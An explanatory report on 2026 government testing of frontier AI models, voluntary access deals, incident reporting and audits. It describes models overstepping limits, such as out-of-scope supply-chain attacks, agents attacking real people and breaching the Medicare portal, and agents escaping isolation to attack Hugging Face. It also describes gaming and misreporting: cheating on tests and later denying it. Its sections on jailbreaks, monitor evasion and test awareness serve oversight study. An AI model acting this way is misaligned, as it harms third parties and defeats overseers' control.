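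The institute can still get extensive access. Nolan reports that in July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a live internet connection and with key cyber-safety filters turned off. Sol was due to launch publicly that same month, so the tests don't show how early the institute gets access.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is the best evidence so far of how voluntary the American process is. Trump had signed the order by then, but the framework did not yet exist.

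OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. On 24 June he discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it, a source told Axios. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release. The source said they intervened because the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

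OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, but accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the companies' participation. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report by The Information that it approved them case by case. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Approving customers one by one would come close to the licensing that section 3(c) rules out, whereas receiving a list would not.

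According to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), the White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI, and the release was due on 9 July. That was 13 days after the limited preview began, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told staff to expect.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. OpenAI also publicly objected that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It said it was cooperating because this looked like the strongest path to a broad release, which suggests it thought refusing would probably delay the release more than agreeing would.

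OpenAI had good reason to think so, because the Commerce Department had just forced its main rival to pull two models. OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before then, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of its cooperation. But showing officials a model is a much smaller concession than holding it back from paying customers. Because OpenAI didn't refuse, we still don't know what would have happened to a company that did.

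### Arguments for and against voluntary access

The main argument for voluntary access is speed. The administration went from a signed order to a finished framework in two months. A statute can take years, and its definitions may be out of date by the time it passes. NIST says it drafted the CAISI agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with new models.

Testers also get more from engineers who want to help. A cooperative developer can remove the safeguards, explain strange results and get the model running properly on a classified network. If compelled by law, the same company might hand over only what the law lists and send every further question to its lawyers. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models show that developers will share valuable secrets without a legal order.

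It is harder to say how much more companies share than they would under a law. Those that take part in the new process may face detailed questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), according to the Congressional Research Service. They may answer more freely if they have negotiated the terms themselves. Ropes & Gray advises clients to scrutinise the protections for intellectual property before opting in. The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive model details in federal systems would be a target for attackers, though a mandatory scheme would carry the same risk.

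A voluntary process misses any developer that declines to take part, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to decline. Companies that take part can limit what testers see and for how long. The government may not have enough staff to use the time it gets. Bearman points out that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for independent evaluators who could share the work.

Other critics think the process isn't really voluntary. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces". Ropes & Gray expects that broad participation could turn voluntary steps into a standard companies feel they have to meet.

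The process can be both too weak and too coercive. A developer may legally ignore an official's request, so the public can't be sure that a dangerous model will get a proper test. But the developer also needs the government's goodwill for contracts and export licences, so it may give in to a request that no law supports. An informal request leaves no formal decision for a court to review, and a secret framework gives the company no public standard to cite.

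Smaller developers have less to bargain with, and most don't know the rules. Early access to a powerful model is also commercially valuable, so trusted partners gain an advantage over their competitors. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria, and that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the government's evaluation standards. These centres already work with the Pentagon and don't take money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decisions.

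Both proposals could be adopted within a voluntary process, and the framework could also be published without the classified threshold. These changes would make the process fairer to companies that take part or want to, but the government still could not test a closed model if its developer refused to share it.

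## What government tests have found and what developers did about it

Once a developer shares a model, government testers must turn a broad worry, such as criminals using AI to break into companies, into something they can measure. UK AISI publishes far more of this work than CAISI does, so most of what the public knows about the 2026 results comes from Britain.

### How testers build an evaluation

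Testers start with a threat, which in UK AISI's hacking tests is an attacker who wants to take over an organisation's network. They then choose tasks that such an attacker would have to carry out. The institute has 95 small tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Real attacks require many such steps in sequence, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through.

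To put a score in context, testers estimate how long a human expert would need. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that UK AISI thought could take an expert about 12 hours. An estimate is rougher than timing real experts, but by this estimate the model was about 70 times faster, so it would still be faster even if the estimate were badly wrong.

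A model rarely does the same thing twice, so testers run each task several times. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, cost money, so testers also limit how many the model can use on each attempt. In April 2026, UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and the best model was still improving as it approached the limit.

In some tests, government testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. In others, they leave the safeguards on and record how long it takes to find a jailbreak, a way of tricking the model into breaking its rules. News reports often don't distinguish between the two kinds of test, so a headline about a model that breaks into networks may describe a version the public can't use.

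After the runs, testers read the logs, partly to catch cheating. UK AISI defines cheating as doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden to reach a goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). All five frontier models the institute tested cheated, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most wouldn't admit it afterwards, so asking the model can't replace reading the log.

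The testers then report to the developer, whose engineers need enough detail to reproduce any jailbreak they found. The testers leave that detail out of anything they publish.

### The simulated network attacks

UK AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

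Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs, so it is capable of the attack, but ten runs are too few to establish how reliably. The observed success rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, three or more successes would occur less than 3 percent of the time, and three or fewer would be about as rare if the true rate were 65 percent.

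UK AISI reported that a later version finished 6 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval for its success rate runs from 26 to 88 percent, which overlaps heavily with the first version's. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least this wide would still appear 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Cooling Tower, a second range that imitates the systems running industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The first version never finished it, and the later one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts in the institute's first report and 3 of 10 in a later one, a difference too small to show improvement.

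The Last Ones range had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access. There is no sign that the published result changed the model's release. Anthropic had already limited it to selected partners when it announced the model on 7 April, before the institute published. The institute responded to the result by building harder ranges.

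The hardest cybersecurity test so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to build with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. The designers did not deliberately include a way to break in, and the testers turned off the models' cyber safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

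Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's cyber range in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck, but they are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74 percent. The five hours cited in headlines was the time of the fastest run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

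A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. The network also had no security team watching it, no real users and one important Windows protection switched off. UK AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could indeed help a model do better, but the models could also do worse on a version without the setup error.

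The institute published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so publication came too late to affect the launch. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards, with an extra security review for anyone wanting wider access. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports this reply but does not link the safeguards to the test.

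The visible effect was on advice to defenders. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress had changed the risks for every organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they can't monitor. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, added that the test didn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

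### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its task

UK AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra examined whether the model stays within the limits its operators set. The institute tested Astra before release, in a simulation, with the model's cyber filters off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

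The testers then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often requested permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

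Those percentages are reported without the number of runs. If every model had the same number, the smallest that fits both figures is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The intervals would then be roughly 17 to 44 percent for Astra and 1 to 17 percent for Sol, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. GPT-5.5 made no attacks, but with 48 runs its true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

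In OpenAI's own tests of browsing and office work, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites 34 serious flags for Astra in an OpenAI simulation of 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI mostly looked at ordinary work, where serious violations are rare, while the institute gave the model a hard hacking task without its filters. OpenAI's figures offer some reassurance to a company using Astra for office work, but the institute's results are more relevant to anyone leaving it alone with a difficult security job.

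OpenAI has since qualified its claims. In a change log dated 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. OpenAI made that change 19 days before the institute published and may have had other reasons for doing so.

OpenAI went ahead with the release, rolling Astra out from 3 September with safeguards designed to block this behaviour. The institute published its findings on 28 September. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links those findings to OpenAI's later decision to hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but gives no source for the link. If confirmed, this would be the strongest example of a government finding stopping a release. However, Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, attributed the decision to OpenAI's internal tests. The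 institute may have influenced OpenAI privately, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

### The July test on the live internet

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges. The testers turned off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents live internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused. The institute has found no resulting harm.

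On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. They were relying on general network monitoring because nobody had set up a way to watch the agents as they worked.

The institute accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. Agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake is only a partial explanation. OpenAI points out that the prompt named the networks in scope but didn't explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet, which the institute also lists as a possible cause.

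Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, which gives a rate of 21 percent and an interval from about 10 to 36 percent. The five remaining models shared 44 runs and have no recorded violations, but that isn't strong evidence that they are safe. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing 100 clean runs in a row is:

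(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model that fails in about 3 percent of runs still has a 5 percent chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure. The five models averaged only about nine runs each. By the same standard, nine runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28 percent, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Standard intervals assume that runs don't affect each other, so these are probably too narrow.

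UK AISI changed more after the test than the developers did. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. It resumed most of the work around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic ran its own analysis and said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic also called the behaviour important to study, but announced no change to Mythos 5's availability in response.

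### What CAISSI has published

CAISI published its first results under its original name, from joint tests with UK AISI. UK AISI lists these as tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. Since then, CAISI's best-known public evaluations have been of Chinese open-weight models.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The centre also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, a political test that has little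 to do with dangerous capabilities.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. This appears to be CAISI's latest public evaluation, since the centre has stopped publishing its research.

In a separate study, UK AISI found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

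These findings had no visible effect on the Chinese developers, which have no agreement with CAISI. The evaluations are more useful to buyers, who can choose another model or add their own filters.

### Repairs and delays

The clearest example of a fix followed a 2025 test in which CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. OpenAI and Anthropic have also credited UK AISI with finding jailbreaks that they then fixed. In these cases the developer confirmed the finding and described its response, which is much better evidence that the test led to the fix than a new safeguard appearing after a test.

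The British government claims a broader effect for this work. The time UK AISI needed to find a general jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Some of that improvement probably came from the institute's reports, but developers also have their own reasons to block jailbreaks and their own staff working to do so. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to jailbreaks.

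Delayed releases are rarer. The clearest case is GPT-5.6, which was released in stages and which officials tested before they cleared the wider launch. But they haven't published any test result that justified either the delay or the clearance.

Developers have good reason to prefer repairing a model to delaying its release. Engineers may take a day or a few weeks to close a jailbreak, and the repair improves the product. A delay means lost sales and gives rivals time to catch up, so a voluntary system will probably produce many more repairs than delays.

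### Objections to the tests

Critics often complain that the tests are too short. UK AISI largely agrees, and it has shown that raising the limit on computing changes both how capable a model looks and how fast frontier models appear to improve. It now sets higher limits, and it has released software that keeps a test running where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. It also presents its results as the minimum a model can do. Such results can support a warning, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but they can't provide reassurance, because a model that fails in a short test might succeed in a longer one.

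Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent in a sealed environment and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. UK AISI calls this kind of awareness the main limitation of its September results on Astra.

Test awareness can also make a model look less safe. In a recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about how they would be graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). A model may break the rules if it treats the task as a harmless simulation. OpenAI's answer is to combine fixed tests with monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for failures.

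UK AISI tried to separate the two explanations for Mythos 5's behaviour in July. It gave the model a summary of its earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, The Indian Express reports. Sometimes it agreed that an attack would cause harm and then went ahead. At other times it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. The institute calls this motivated reasoning. If it is right, a model's belief that it is in a test may partly be an excuse for what it was going to do anyway, and a more realistic simulation wouldn't solve the problem.

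Developers' control over access is harder for the institutes to deal with. A test covers one version of a model, and UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview suggest that later versions can differ noticeably. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, the institute's leaders raised the related problem of models that developers use internally, Inc. Russia reports. They also warned that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to them. The institute plans to publish draft standards on monitoring and transparency, but these will be voluntary too.

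## Incident reports, investigations and outside audits

Government testers mostly see a model shortly before or after its release. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or evaluating agents on their own systems. Officials could not discover these incidents by testing, so they had to rely on someone telling them.

The developer is best placed to report an incident because it has the logs of what its agents did, but it also has the most to lose from a report. A victim may notice strange traffic or a changed file but be unable to tell that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose. CNA reports that AI companies disclosed some of the year's breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. An agency or a legislature can also open an inquiry and demand records, though it usually needs some reason for suspicion first.

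NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from May, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. An incident report is a formal notice about one event, sent to a designated government body. In Australia that summer, OpenAI eventually sent a notice, but to an inbox for tips from the public.

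### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without a password, read some internal program files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

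Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident very serious but its impact relatively minor, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). He also said the agent had used three other government websites as a member of the public might. That description is too lenient if the agent was trying to get data that one of those agencies doesn't publish.

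Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. The table uses eastern Australian time, in which the breach happened in the early morning of 19 June.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally by this date. | 54 |
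| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline. | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. | 92 |

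The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI discovered what its agent had done through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, apparently up to 54 days after the breach. It then took another 29 days to email the agency. The agency then took between five and six days to find the message, confirm the flaw and shut the portal.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. In this case, the notice would have arrived around 13 August, four weeks earlier. But the deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because it starts only once somebody notices the problem. Better monitoring could have saved more time than even a very strict deadline.

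The same proposal defines an incident unusually broadly. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the release is safe enough. Anything that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if nobody came to harm. This would catch a broken safeguard early. The definition might not cover the Medicare breach, though, because the agent was internal, and a developer might not have written a case for a model it hadn't released.

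OpenAI also caused delay by sending the email to the public tips inbox. It arrived at 2.42am, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff at first rated the incident's impact as "low". A ministerial adviser suggested bringing in the AI Safety Institute, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". Marles had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics.

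The public may not hear about an incident that has been reported to the government. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, and the emails came out two months later because a senator had asked for them.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review but has not released the findings. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is weaker than the new reporting duty suggested by headlines, but Albanese has said that national standards due by the end of 2026 will set out a proper way to notify the government. Ministers also plan a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information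 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and are considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The federal police have not opened an investigation because nobody formally reported a crime.

Companies that report on time may get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. American aviation already has a similar scheme. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and their reports help the regulator find hazards before they cause crashes. But a company could use a quick report to escape responsibility for carelessness. The aviation scheme deals with this risk by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents.

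### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, went public about an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked the platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report from August, the company discovered on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them.

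An American official who read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July could have learned about the attack, but not whose agents were behind it. OpenAI disclosed its role later that month. It isn't clear when the company first told a US agency, and no federal law imposed a general duty to report AI incidents.

OpenAI let METR, the nonprofit evaluator, examine the incident, and much of the detailed public evidence comes from METR. It found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. An outsider looking only at Hugging Face's servers could hardly have worked that out, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

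Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, Axios reported. A Senate committee can subpoena records and witnesses, but a senator's letter alone can't compel either. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, though people often list the investigation among the consequences of the attack. The FTC can still use its power to demand documents, so it doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's account of the attack.

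California's law on reporting AI incidents took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, though a model that deceives its developer can also qualify if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent reading program files on a statistics website probably wouldn't qualify. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the agents were getting around OpenAI's controls.

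### Ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published advice for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or safeguards. The Medicare breach was both a control incident, because an AI system was the source, and a cybersecurity incident, because a computer system was the target.

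The limits can be implicit as well as explicit, so a developer can't dismiss an incident just because nobody had told the agent not to break into a particular website. The agencies do exclude actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. That is reasonable, since the attacker is at fault, but a developer may have to investigate for some time before it knows whether an attacker caused the incident.

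The first two practices cover preparation. Developers should give agents only the access they need, run them on single-use machines where possible and restrict their internet connections to an approved list. They should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in these controls. Staff should practise responding to incidents and have a channel through which outsiders can report problems. Senior leaders should allow a run to start only if they find the risk acceptable, which leaves the decision with the company.

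For detection (practices 3 and 4), developers should watch the model, the software around it and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and their logs. They can plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. They should also attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. If one AI model checks another's output for misconduct, that output could contain text designed to fool the monitor.

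The fifth practice is to preserve evidence. A model changes throughout training, so the version that misbehaved may be gone by the time anyone investigates unless someone saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that moment). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that developers should keep the relevant checkpoints, the test environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter undetected. Developers should also keep records of rejected actions, which show what an agent tried before it found something that worked. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family, which are less likely to share the suspect model's blind spots.

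A National Law Review article for companies recommends running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings stay legally privileged. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could keep the frankest account of an incident from outside investigators.

The sixth practice is shutdown. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should decide in advance what triggers it, including unintended activity, a failed control, or a monitor that goes down or shows signs of tampering. Affected agents should stop automatically, and staff should pause similar ones. In the Hugging Face attack, stopping one agent would have left hundreds of others running. Staff should then revoke any passwords or keys the agents obtained, rebuild the affected machines and remove any back doors.

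Before restarting (practice 7), the developer should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also be careful about how it retrains the model, because training it only to avoid what the monitor caught may teach it to hide the behaviour better.

The last three practices concern reporting. Under practice 8, the developer notifies everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those whose systems the agents only passed through to reach another target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their security staff. Under practice 9, it first meets its legal duties, such as reporting cyber incidents to CISA, and then voluntarily sends information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain why the agent acted as it did as well as which system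 it got into. Under practice 10, the developer informs the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

Near-miss reports could be the most useful to the government, because they reveal a weak control before it fails. They are also the easiest to leave out, since no victim is likely to complain. The practices may gain some legal force even without a statute. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, so a company that ignored them could have trouble defending itself in a lawsuit.

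### The Super Intelligence Force and reporting rules

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its report is due by 12 February 2027. That week its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated", but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

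The Force's first case involved Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies fix their systems. He used the case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

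Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is building a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November he told colleagues about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA. The Force also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

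It is still unclear whether developers will have to use Michael's system. Clayton says the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". But without a reporting rule, officials can only ask for reports or threaten to use a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. A company threatened this way may report more than it needs to one month and hold back the next, depending on how it judges the mood in Washington. A written rule specifying which incidents to report, to whom and how quickly would be easier to follow and enforce.

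### What an audit examines

A model test measures what a model can do or how it behaves, while in an audit an outsider checks whether a company does what it is supposed to do. If a developer claims that its staff investigate every serious alarm about an agent within an hour, a tester could give the agent a hard task and see whether it sets off an alarm. An auditor would take a sample of past alarms, compare the logs with the staff's records, work out how long each response took, and find out whether anyone could have deleted an alarm without leaving a trace.

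If an auditor checks 40 randomly chosen alarms and finds that staff handled them all properly, the true failure rate could still be around 7 percent. The same limit applies to a series of test runs with no failures. The auditor also needs to know that the company has supplied a complete list of alarms to choose from.

In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data-storage company Everpure says auditors need records of what data a model learned from, how it changed over time and what it did after deployment. Wright has a commercial interest in people keeping more data, but an auditor without those records would have to take the developer's word for much of what happened.

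A model can do well in every test even if the company's staff ignore alarms, and excellent procedures don't guarantee a safe model. No test of OpenAI's model would have revealed that the company might wait 29 days to tell Australia about a breach, but an auditor could have asked how staff report incidents and looked at how they had handled earlier ones. However, auditors measure a company against a standard, so a company that takes a month to report a breach will still pass if the standard allows that delay.

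### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September, whose full title includes "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, each company should have controls to monitor dangerous capabilities and stop its models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check those controls. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

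According to the White House statement on their 3 December meeting with officials, quoted by CNA, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they will announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by that date, which is a softer promise.

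A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. An early start could be useful if the auditor helps identify gaps, but it becomes a problem if the auditor helps write the standards and later has to judge them.

The Accord lets the company choose its auditor, and no federal agency supervises compliance. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and no requirement to publish the reports. The board committee reads the report, but the public may have to rely on the company's description of it. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the committee should make sure managers fix it, but the Accord doesn't specify how, by when, or whether the company must delay a release.

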